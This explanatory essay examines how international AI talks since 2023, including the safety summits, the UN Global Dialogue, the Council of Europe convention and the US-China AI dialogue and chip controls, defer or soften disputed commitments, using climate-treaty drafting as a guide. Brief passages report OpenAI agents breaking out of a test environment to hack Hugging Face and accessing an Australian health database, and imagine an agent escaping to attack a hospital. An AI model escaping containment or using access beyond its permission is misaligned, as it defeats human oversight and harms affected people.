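# Do deferred or softened commitments in international AI talks settle disagreement or postpone it?

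## What it means to defer or soften a commitment

Since 2023 governments have held several international talks on artificial intelligence. Many concern safety, such as which tests developers should run before releasing a powerful system. Others concern compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems and the amount of calculation they supply. States disagree on both subjects, and some do not want binding rules at all. Talks like these tend to end with governments signing something weaker than some of them wanted or agreeing to return to the difficult issues later, and they seldom break down openly.

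Deferral here means leaving a disputed point out of an agreement, to be decided later, with or without a set date. Softening means keeping the point in the text but weakening it, for example from a duty to a voluntary aim, or from a negotiation to a discussion. Opinions differ on whether these moves help states settle their differences over time or only postpone the quarrel. Some disputes may also be best left unsettled, as long as the states keep them under control. Judging between these views requires knowing how the wording works, and there is an unusually frank account of this from climate diplomacy.

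### How negotiators write around a disagreement

This account comes mostly from Susan Biniaz, who was the US State Department's lead climate lawyer from 1989 to 2017 and returned to government from 2021 to 2025. In *Comma but Differentiated Responsibilities*, Biniaz (2016) collected about thirty drafting devices from talks she had taken part in. Some find a middle ground between two opposed views, and others are cosmetic changes that help a government accept a result it dislikes. The most relevant here are deliberate imprecision and postponement, which, she writes, have "resolved" (her quotation marks) an issue by sidestepping it, so that the parties keep their positions.

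Grist's *Phaseout or phasedown*, an article on the language of climate talks, discusses the phrase "support shall be provided". "Shall" signals a legal duty, so poorer countries could go home with a promise of help in binding language. But the phrase leaves out who would provide the support, so no particular rich country had promised anything.

Another example is the line in the 1992 climate convention that developed countries "should take the lead". *Global Climate Change Governance*, a history from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), recounts from Biniaz's catalogue that the parties agreed on the line but not on the reason for it. Some thought developed countries should lead because they had caused most of the problem, some because they had more money and technology, and some for both reasons. The reason matters because a duty based on capability passes to any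 country that grows rich, while one based on past emissions stays with the old emitters. The drafters left the reason out, and everybody signed. Wording chosen so that each side can read it its own way and sign is called constructive ambiguity.

Biniaz gave a third example in an interview, Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CleanLaw EP112 Transcript* (2026). At the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, the US delegation needed an emissions target to offer. The House of Representatives had passed a climate bill that included a 17% cut, but the Senate had not. So the United States offered a cut "in the range of 17%", in line with the legislation it anticipated. This gave other governments a number without giving the Senate grounds to complain that the delegation had committed it to one.

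A 2013 compromise on aviation emissions combined several devices. The European Union had extended its emissions trading law to flights to and from its territory, and many other states objected. *I Beg to Differ* (Biniaz, 2017) describes the compromise: the EU would suspend its law, and the members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, would work out a global scheme for decision at their 2016 assembly. This deferred the decision to a set date. The EU's suspension also resembled a standstill, a promise not to change the situation while a dispute stays open, although only the EU had anything to suspend.

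Serious negotiation over ICAO's aviation scheme started only after states had concluded the Paris climate agreement in December 2015, partly because they feared that a position taken in one forum would weaken them in the other. They then had to decide which countries would join first. They could not agree on criteria, and they rejected a list without criteria because even that might look like a new category of states. In October 2016 they adopted an opt-in that let each state volunteer for the early phases for any reason and withdraw at set intervals. ICAO's secretariat would publish "information" about the volunteers, not a "list". Within a week, 66 states with 86.5% of international aviation activity had volunteered. Biniaz suspects that the right to withdraw helped, since some governments will not volunteer for something they cannot leave. States that volunteer are still expected to carry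 out the requirements in full, so the scheme is less soft than it sounds.

China still wanted the resolution to mention developed countries taking the lead, but the United States would not accept a two-tier rule. Both accepted a sentence that encourages all states to volunteer, "noting that developed States, which have already volunteered, are taking the lead", and adds that several other states have volunteered too. This wording included the phrase China wanted, but as a statement of fact that placed no obligation on any state.

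The largest deferral is the framework convention and protocol, in which states sign a general treaty first and add specific duties in later treaties called protocols. In the interview, Biniaz describes the first treaty as a way to bring in as many countries as possible without scaring them off, so it usually has an objective, some broad commitments and a set of institutions, and little that countries would find painful. The 1992 climate convention followed this pattern, though it included an emissions aim for developed countries. The paragraphs containing that aim, which she calls convoluted, would probably have been unacceptable to someone had they been clear. On her reading, those countries were to aim for 1990 levels by 2000 but had no obligation to reach them. The ambiguity persists in IISD's history, which describes the convention as having no legally binding targets but also as having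 "required" those countries to cut to that level.

### Consensus and mandates

Much of this drafting makes sense only in light of the consensus rule, which lets any one state block a decision by objecting. The UN climate talks, with 198 parties, work this way. Before the Paris conference, delegates and campaigners had proposed names for the long-term emissions goal such as decarbonization, carbon neutrality and net zero. All of them failed because each was unacceptable to someone, according to a talk by Biniaz that McMahon reports in *Inside The Paris Agreement*. Oil exporters disliked any mention of carbon, others disliked the word "zero", and the parties ended up with "balance". Under the same rule, tiny matters can threaten the talks. *Bali High* (2007), a participant's report on the international law blog Opinio Juris, describes the Bali climate talks as close to falling apart over confusion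 about a comma, a day past their deadline.

When countries can't agree even on soft wording, a conference can "take note" of a document without adopting or rejecting it. The Copenhagen conference did this in 2009 with an accord that leaders of the major economies and coalitions had drafted behind closed doors. Several developing countries that felt excluded had blocked its adoption.

The other tool is the mandate, the text that sets out what a negotiating body may do, by when, and whether the result may be binding. States fight hard over mandates because a mandate can rule out an outcome before anyone has argued for it. The mandate that led to the Paris Agreement, for example, required a result with some kind of legal force that would apply to every party. Biniaz takes this as a plain signal that states would not repeat the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets only for developed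 countries. Mandates can also be ambiguous. States agreed on this one in Durban in 2011, and *Unconstructive Ambiguity in the Durban Climate Deal of COP 17 / CMP 7* (2012) criticizes the compromises made there for leaving the structure of the future regime uncertain.

A negotiation also differs from a dialogue in its mandate. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a facilitative process, meaning a body or meeting that helps states exchange views or carry out promises but cannot bind or penalise them. Such a process can lead to a rule only if states give it, or another body, a new mandate. States sometimes do this. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service on UN talks, delegates at the Bali climate talks worked on how to follow up a "Dialogue" on long-term climate action, and spent much of their time on a two-year process that was to finish by December 2009.

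### One clause in four versions

Suppose that states are negotiating a treaty on very large AI training runs. The clause is invented, but its wording follows the climate examples.

1. "Each Party shall limit the compute used in any single training run to the ceiling in Annex A."
2. "Each Party should, as appropriate, limit the compute used in large training runs."
3. "The Parties shall consider, at their meeting in 2029, whether to limit the compute used in large training runs."
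4. "The Parties will hold a dialogue on the compute used in large training runs."

Now suppose that in 2028 a company in one of these states plans a run above the ceiling.

Under "shall limit", the government has to stop the run or break the treaty. Stopping the run requires a domestic law and some way of measuring compute. If the government fails, other parties can accuse it of a breach, but any consequences depend on the rest of the treaty.

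Under "should, as appropriate, limit", the government can let the run go ahead without breaking its commitment. "Should" marks an action as advised, not required, according to *Climate negotiations terminology*, UN CC:Learn's pocket guide for delegates. "As appropriate" weakens the commitment further. Ian Fry, a former negotiator for Tuvalu and the Solomon Islands, told Grist that when donors attach these words to a funding promise, they determine their own obligation. Here the government that hosts the company would judge whether a limit was appropriate. The softened wording also drops the ceiling, so even a willing state has no number to apply. Only a shared statement that limits are a good idea remains, and critics can quote it.

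"Shall consider" restores the legal duty, but only as a duty to take up the question. The company may train its model, and in 2029 the government must discuss the question with the others, though "no" or "not yet" would satisfy the clause. Fry counts "consider" as a delay mechanism for this reason. This version binds states more firmly than the "should" clause, which sets a norm without a legal duty to follow it, but it sets no norm of its own. If the parties added that no state shall permit a run above the ceiling until 2029, they would have a standstill, and the 2028 run could not go ahead, even though nobody had conceded the argument.

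The dialogue clause provides for a meeting. Grist's article lists "will" as a non-binding verb, so even the meeting is a political promise, not a legal duty. The clause no longer contains the word "limit", so the government could comply by attending and giving a presentation on its company's new model.

The four versions run roughly from most to least obligation, which is not the same as most to least effect. An agreement's effect is called its depth, meaning how far it makes states act differently from how they would have acted without it. If the ceiling in Annex A is higher than anything a company plans to train, "shall limit" is binding but has no depth, while a "should" that a government takes seriously has some. Some choices of verb also matter little. Kaveh Guilanpour, who negotiated for the EU, the UK and the small island states, told Grist that "urge", "encourage" and "invite" differ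 little, and that delegates may pluck such words out at the last moment. The choice between "shall" and "should" does matter. In 2015 a late draft of the Paris Agreement used "shall" in the passage on economy-wide targets for rich countries, where the United States wanted "should". The stronger word could have meant submitting the treaty to the Senate, which was likely to reject it. John Kerry, then Secretary of State, refused to accept it, and the conference leadership corrected the word as a typo.

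### Four ways a postponed dispute can end

A dispute that negotiators have put off can end in four ways, and each should leave different traces.

| Outcome | What it means | What one would observe |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | The parties accept a rule and follow it | States that had opposed the rule keep to it even when that is costly, and nobody reopens the point |
| Managed | The parties still disagree, but a restraint holds | Governments go on stating opposed positions, yet none does the disputed thing, although at least one could |
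| Carried over | The same dispute returns unchanged | The same states raise the same objections at the next meeting, and nothing has restrained them in between |
| Displaced | The dispute returns elsewhere or as unilateral action | The point turns up in another forum, or a state acts alone through its own laws |

The most obvious unilateral action on AI is export controls, national rules that require a licence to export certain goods, such as advanced AI chips. Someone who read only the minutes of a safety summit would miss these controls, and might think an issue was settled because it was not discussed.

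A signature is poor evidence that a disagreement has been settled. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol, but the Senate had already voted 95 to 0 to oppose any treaty of that kind, and the Clinton administration never submitted it for approval. Ratification is better evidence but still not enough. The Senate approved the 1992 climate convention by a practically unanimous voice vote after Republicans were assured that its emissions aim was not binding, so the vote hardly shows that senators had accepted a limit. In January 2026 the White House announced that the United States would leave the convention. When a text is deliberately ambiguous, signatures show only that each government found a reading it liked. The evidence that counts is how states behave afterwards, over a period that includes the date on which the parties promised to decide and at least one moment when some state would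 have gained by breaking the rule.

A dispute can also change category. The EU's aviation law was a case of displacement because it applied a regional law to a global problem. Once the EU suspended the law, the dispute was managed. The 2016 resolution gave states a rule they might accept, but nobody could know when it was adopted whether they would follow it, and offsetting was not due to begin until 2021.

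A single agreement can settle some disagreements and postpone others. In 2016, ICAO's members agreed to exempt states with little air traffic from the organization's carbon-offsetting scheme, starting with its second phase, after refusing to use traffic to determine which states joined first. The same resolution still referred to developed countries "taking the lead", twenty-four years after the UN climate convention had left open why they should.

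## What the AI safety talks have put off since 2023

One deferral from the AI summits came with a date. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers planned to work out how much risk from an AI system is too much, and to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. The Paris summit in February 2025 adopted no such limits, and neither did the following one, in New Delhi in February 2026.

### The thresholds plan

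The plan followed from the first summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration together with the European Union. They accepted that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they did not specify which capabilities would make a model that dangerous, or what a government should do if it found one.

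In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU wanted to address this gap by identifying risk thresholds, the levels at which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer added safeguards. Their examples included a model that could help a terrorist group build a chemical or biological weapon, and one that could evade human oversight. If governments agreed on a threshold, any of them could cite it when telling a company to hold back a model.

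The wording of the Seoul Ministerial Statement was already soft. Ministers expressed only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. A single discussion paper would have met that ambition, and the ministers did not commit to producing proposals or adopting them. China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign this text.

Companies made a firmer promise at the same summit. Sixteen AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which each promised to set its own risk thresholds and publish them in a safety framework before the Paris summit. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Several companies, including Meta, published frameworks in time, but governments still had not set the common thresholds that were their part of the plan.

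Abhishek Singh, an Indian official, and Henri Verdier, a French one, co-chaired the working group on governance that met in preparation for the Paris summit. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes seven months of meetings between 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. The group looked for points of consensus. It also mapped the fields that AI governance covers, including safety frameworks, a task that doesn't require anyone to choose a limit.

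About sixty countries, including China and India, then signed the summit's Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. In a short passage on safety, the signatories praise the two earlier summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there", meaning the promises companies had made. The statement contains no thresholds and no new date for them, so the deferral became open-ended.

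The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the text for nearly opposite reasons. The British government complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not properly address the harder questions about national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation and said the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". A redraft could hardly have satisfied both governments, because stronger language on security risks would have brought the text closer to the British position but further from the American one.

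Both governments did endorse the New Delhi declaration a year later, as did China. That text calls for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" and recognises voluntary measures by industry, but it sets no risk thresholds and does not revive the Seoul plan. The United States endorsed it without changing its position. At the summit Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, as The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reported. He could still support the declaration because it imposed no such governance. Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its complaint in Paris, since the new text addressed that complaint no better than the Paris one had.

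The change of government in Washington explains much of what happened to the thresholds. The Biden administration had signed in Seoul, but by the time of the Paris summit nine months later, Donald Trump was president and the plan had lost one of its most important supporters. Thresholds agreed in Seoul might not have survived either, given how US administrations have treated climate treaties. But they would at least have given other governments a written number or definition to use.

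### A UN forum and its mandate

Alongside the summits, UN members created a forum open to all of them, as they had promised in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital policy. The General Assembly established the forum by consensus on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the forum's official page. The forum meets once a year, and a scientific panel set up at the same time presents its findings at each session.

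The stated purpose of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and to facilitate open discussion of AI governance, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. This does not include negotiating rules. The mandate also excludes military AI, and autonomous weapons have separate UN talks. At the opening in Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres acknowledged that although the Dialogue was about civilian AI, "AI does not respect that line", because armies use the same models and chips (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

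The mandate does include one task that goes beyond talking. The co-chairs of the second session must hold consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. Joris de Mooij of New York University writes in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) that these understandings will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. Like the Seoul plan, this defers agreement to a set date, but it aims for a more modest result, since governments could agree that safety testing is a priority area without agreeing on a single test.

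### What states disagreed about in Geneva

The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. Estonia's ambassador Rein Tammsaar, one of the two co-chairs, hoped it would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945. At a related summit in Geneva that week, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among all 193 members "almost impossible", according to *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). She also urged governments and companies to protect children from AI harms without waiting for a global framework or the next session.

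One disagreement was about what the Dialogue should address first. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, that is, help for countries that lack computing power, data and trained people. Most other groups put safety first. For many governments, the pressing problem is apparently having too little AI, which a limit on the most advanced models would not address.

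The written statements also differed on human rights. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, compares them and concludes that a human rights approach divides governments. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did those of Türkiye and Japan. But a government may leave a subject out because it has other priorities or expects others to raise it, so silence is weak evidence of opposition. Japan, for example, has signed the Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights, described below.

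According to the same analysis, the statements contained very little about which forum should keep AI from becoming a threat to peace or security, but the prospects were better for commitments on access to AI technology, which most participants kept coming back to. Even on access, funding was deferred. Baerbock said in Geneva that a proposed UN fund for AI would go to the Assembly's next annual session, which began in September, and that it was too early to discuss figures.

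Civil society groups wanted the co-chairs to go much further and include red lines in their summary of the session, according to the *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* from CADE, an alliance of such groups. The red lines included bans on mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, manipulative AI design, AI that uses lethal force, and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse.

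Tammsaar and his co-chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, published their 18-page summary on 8 September. Such a summary commits no government, since states neither vote on it nor sign it. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence":

- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh the opportunities against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
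- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, and closing them takes investment and cooperation.
- Governments and others must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, above all the protection of children.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work on it together.

None of the four areas sets a limit on what a developer may build, and none includes any of the red lines. Human rights do appear, although the written statements had differed on them. The emphasis on children may have helped, since hardly any government will argue against protecting children. Views were also converging on the need to "identify areas of possible convergence", which is part of the fourth area.

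The co-chairs did acknowledge, in a sentence de Mooij quotes, that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The sentence is honest and covers almost everything in dispute, from military AI to whether the world needs a regulator, but it is too general to identify any government's position. A delegate preparing for the next session would learn from it which topics are disputed, but not what anyone would accept.

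The Dialogue's second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October the Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair it. De Mooij argues in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that the Dialogue draws its legitimacy from including everyone, which also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum all participants will accept.

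### The Security Council briefing

Unlike the Dialogue, the Security Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, although any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto them. On 23 September 2026, France, which held the Council's presidency, convened a ministerial briefing there on the risks of the most advanced AI.

The meeting's timing was connected to two incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents. In July, a swarm of them had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. De Mooij's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) recounts both events and describes the briefing as the Council's first meeting specifically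 on safety risks from increasingly capable AI.

The mandate was again at issue, because France first had to show that the subject belonged in the Council. It argued that AI gives more people access to dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise, which would make it a matter of international security. A European diplomat told Reuters that such issues fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate", in a report The Straits Times ran as *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*.

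Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports fairly concrete proposals from the invited speakers. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and adding ways for states to verify what advanced models can do. Altman's standards would cover much of what the ministers in Seoul had meant to cover by February 2025.

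Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he supported dialogue itself, and Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he wanted cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. That is close to what the Global Dialogue already does. Washington therefore wants international cooperation to go no further than this soft version, which is a serious obstacle to turning the Dialogue into something firmer.

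China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and called for a global framework with broad consensus soon. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he also defended each country's right to choose its own AI technology and attacked exclusive "small circles" that force countries to pick sides. He promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai that other states can join. This body already gives China a second forum if the UN does not produce a framework.

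Fu repeated the main points at another Council debate on 24 November. He warned against "overstretching the concept of national security" and against technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). The complaint fits US export controls on chips, though he does not name them in the report. His support for a framework is not yet evidence that China would accept limits on its own developers. As long as the United States objects to any global framework, China can ask for one without having to agree to its contents.

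France also called for an international framework to regulate AI. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave protecting the public to technology companies. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, which would add another forum. The United States and China were discussing a channel for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, separate from the system Bengio had proposed for everyone.

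### A binding treaty with a softer rule for companies

One international text on AI does use "shall". The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The United States, Canada and Japan, which are not members, took part in the negotiations. The treaty is more about human rights and democracy than catastrophic accidents, but it shows how states can soften one part of a binding agreement while leaving the rest intact.

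The main dispute was over private companies. The EU wanted the convention to cover them as it covers public authorities, while the United States wanted to limit the automatic duties to the public sector. Under the compromise in Article 3, the convention's principles and obligations apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each party "shall address" the risks from all other companies in a way that fits the convention's purpose. On joining, it must declare whether it will apply the convention's obligations to these companies or take "other appropriate measures".

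Suppose a firm sells software that screens job applicants. In a country that chose the first option, the government would have to make sure that rejected applicants had an effective way to complain if the software violated their rights. A country that chose the second might publish guidance for employers and argue that this was appropriate. Other parties could disagree, and the treaty requires each party to report on what it has done, but their joint meeting cannot impose a penalty. The duty is still binding, and a government that did nothing would break it, but the compromise softened the duty's content by letting each government decide most of it for itself.

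The convention treats prohibitions similarly. A party must assess whether it needs a moratorium or a ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights. This requirement resembles the "shall consider" clause in the invented compute treaty. Governments also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests.

In effect, the dispute over companies has moved into national law. The EU imposes duties on AI companies through its AI Act, and states that prefer lighter rules can keep them without leaving the treaty. A company operating in several jurisdictions will face different rules in each.

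### The disputes in December 2026

None of the disputes in the table has been settled. They don't count as managed either, because none of these government texts contains a standstill, so they all left developers free to train and release more capable models between meetings.

| Issue | Harder version proposed | Version adopted | Status in December 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds for advanced models | Thresholds shared by governments, with proposals due before the Paris summit | Paris signatories "note" companies' voluntary commitments; no thresholds in the New Delhi declaration | No shared thresholds and no new date | Carried over |
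| Global rules for AI | An international framework, which France and China both requested in different forms | A yearly UN dialogue that cannot negotiate rules | US still opposed; "common understandings" due before the September 2027 review | Carried over |
| Prohibited uses | A list of red lines from civil society groups | General support for human rights and child protection in the co-chairs' summary | No red lines among the areas of convergence; next session in May 2027 | Carried over |
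| Reporting of AI incidents | A common definition and a shared international reporting system | None at the Security Council, which heard the proposal at a briefing | The United States and China pursuing a channel of their own | Displaced |
| Duties of private companies | The same treaty obligations for companies as for public authorities | A duty to address risks, by means that each party chooses | Rules for companies differ between national and regional laws | Displaced |

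## What the talks on chips and computing power have left open

The AI safety talks have mostly concerned what developers should do with advanced models, but governments also have disputes about hardware. The United States and China disagree over who may buy the most advanced chips. Poorer countries want access to computing power, but it is unclear who would pay for it. Some researchers want states to cap or monitor the compute used to train a model, but governments have barely discussed this idea with one another.

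### What the May summit left out

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China because it fears the chips would strengthen China's military and AI industry. In 2026 it licensed some sales, but the best chip Chinese customers could buy this way was Nvidia's H200, a step below the company's leading products.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and set up a Board of Trade to bargain over tariffs on "non-sensitive goods". That limit keeps advanced chips, AI and export controls "outside the room", according to *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. The analysis calls the summit's new boards a "management device" rather than a settlement.

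The presidents did agree to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing. So after May the two governments had a forum for discussing the risks of AI, but they had deferred the question of chips without setting a date.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

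The first session of this series took place in September during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the session. Biden administration officials had already met Chinese counterparts for AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but those talks had no second round.

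A few days later Xi made a state visit to Washington, and each government published a list of results. The lists are nearly identical on AI. Both include a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The dialogue's narrow mandate to exchange views makes it a facilitative process, like the UN's Global Dialogue. China's list, which appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), does not mention chips, though it includes items as minor as the loan of two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo.

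The incident channel is the most concrete result, but neither government has explained how it will work. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

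Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese company's test environment and breaks into the network of an American hospital. Nothing published so far specifies whether Beijing would have to report this, or how soon. If Beijing stayed silent, American officials might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack, the kind of misreading the channel is meant to prevent. The September agreement therefore defers the most important decision about the channel, what each government must report and how soon, without setting a date for making it.

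Bessent gave some idea of what the dialogue might cover in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's published list included neither topic.

### A new chip rule before the Shenzhen summit

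On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet again, the US Commerce Department released a rule on "remote access" to chips. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips had been able to rent them in data centres abroad. The department had earlier advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the new rule as a significant change from that position.

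The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips when the exporter knows they are going to a data centre that will serve Chinese companies above a limit of 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure US regulators use to compare chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit covers a single data centre or several linked ones, anywhere in the world, and also applies to companies from other restricted countries. The limit equals the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

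If a data centre in Malaysia already rents 2,000 H200s to a Chinese company, for example, its owner would have 90 days to obtain a licence or risk losing access to future American chips. The department will review applications case by case, as The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes, so the owner might still get one. The rule is therefore less absolute than a ban, and Washington could loosen or tighten it in practice without changing its text.

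The Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. WilmerHale reads this unusual statement as a sign that officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had favoured selling American chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Bessent took a harder line. Bessent also leads the AI dialogue for the United States, so his department is both discussing shared AI risks with China and restricting Chinese access to compute. Washington evidently sees no contradiction, and it has not offered to relax the controls in return for cooperation on safety.

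Beijing sees the two as connected. On 17 November Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the US measures "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and argued that they went against the two countries' common understandings, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

Guo could make that argument because both governments had promised to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". CFR points out that they define the phrase differently. This constructive ambiguity lets China treat a new export control as a breach of the promise and lets the United States maintain that the promise never covered chips.

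### Two accounts of what was agreed

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The Chinese readout called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, but it did not address the chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi did tell Trump that "disagreements that cannot be resolved immediately should be constructively managed", which The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* interprets as a veiled reference to the new rule.

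When that article appeared, the United States had not yet published its own account of the meeting. Most of what is known of the American version comes from remarks Trump and Bessent made the next day. The September rows in the table below compare China's list with the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

| Subject | Chinese account | American account |
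|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue (September) | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue"; the leaders also agreed to use the new term |
| Next session (September) | "in November 2026" | "by November 2026" |
| Human control (November) | AI should always remain under human control | Humans should take part in any military decision made with AI |
| New rules (November) | More communication and coordination on safety risks | "Joint guardrails", with no content or date |
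| Chips (November) | Not in the readout | Only older chips for China, as US policy and not as something the two sides agreed |

The September differences are mostly cosmetic. Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and nobody gives anything up by using his preferred name. The differences over Shenzhen matter more, above all the one on military AI. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that use AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

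Those are two different commitments. An air-defence system that shoots down drones without asking an operator would violate the first but perhaps not the second. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, which also makes it hard to hold either government to them. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden had made a much narrower promise, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing.

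The guardrails are even vaguer. Trump announced them on 20 November, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details about what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he feared losing the American lead. He may have changed his mind, but so far the announcement is only a promise to agree on something later.

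Trump wanted to sell China only "older chips", and he would have accepted selling none. "If we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves", he added. Bessent confirmed that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but he reported a "paucity of orders" as Chinese companies tried to build their own supply. Nvidia disclosed on 17 November that it had stopped shipping its licensed H200s to China. On 23 November, Guo was asked whether Beijing was in talks to buy less advanced chips and replied only that China had already made its position on export controls clear.

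Of the four outcomes set out earlier, the chip dispute counts as displaced, because the United States is acting through its own export law and China is threatening to respond with its own measures. It is not managed, because no restraint has held. Washington extended its controls during the dialogue, and nothing it had publicly agreed with Beijing required it to wait. The two governments do have a standstill on tariffs, under a truce that runs until 10 January 2027.

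The summits may still have had some value. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) considered the September steps important because working groups could keep disputes from escalating. When Xi welcomed Trump in Shenzhen, China had threatened to retaliate over the chip rule but had not yet done so. But Beijing may have held back to protect the tariff truce, in which case the AI dialogue would deserve little of the credit.

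### The November session and the G20 in Miami

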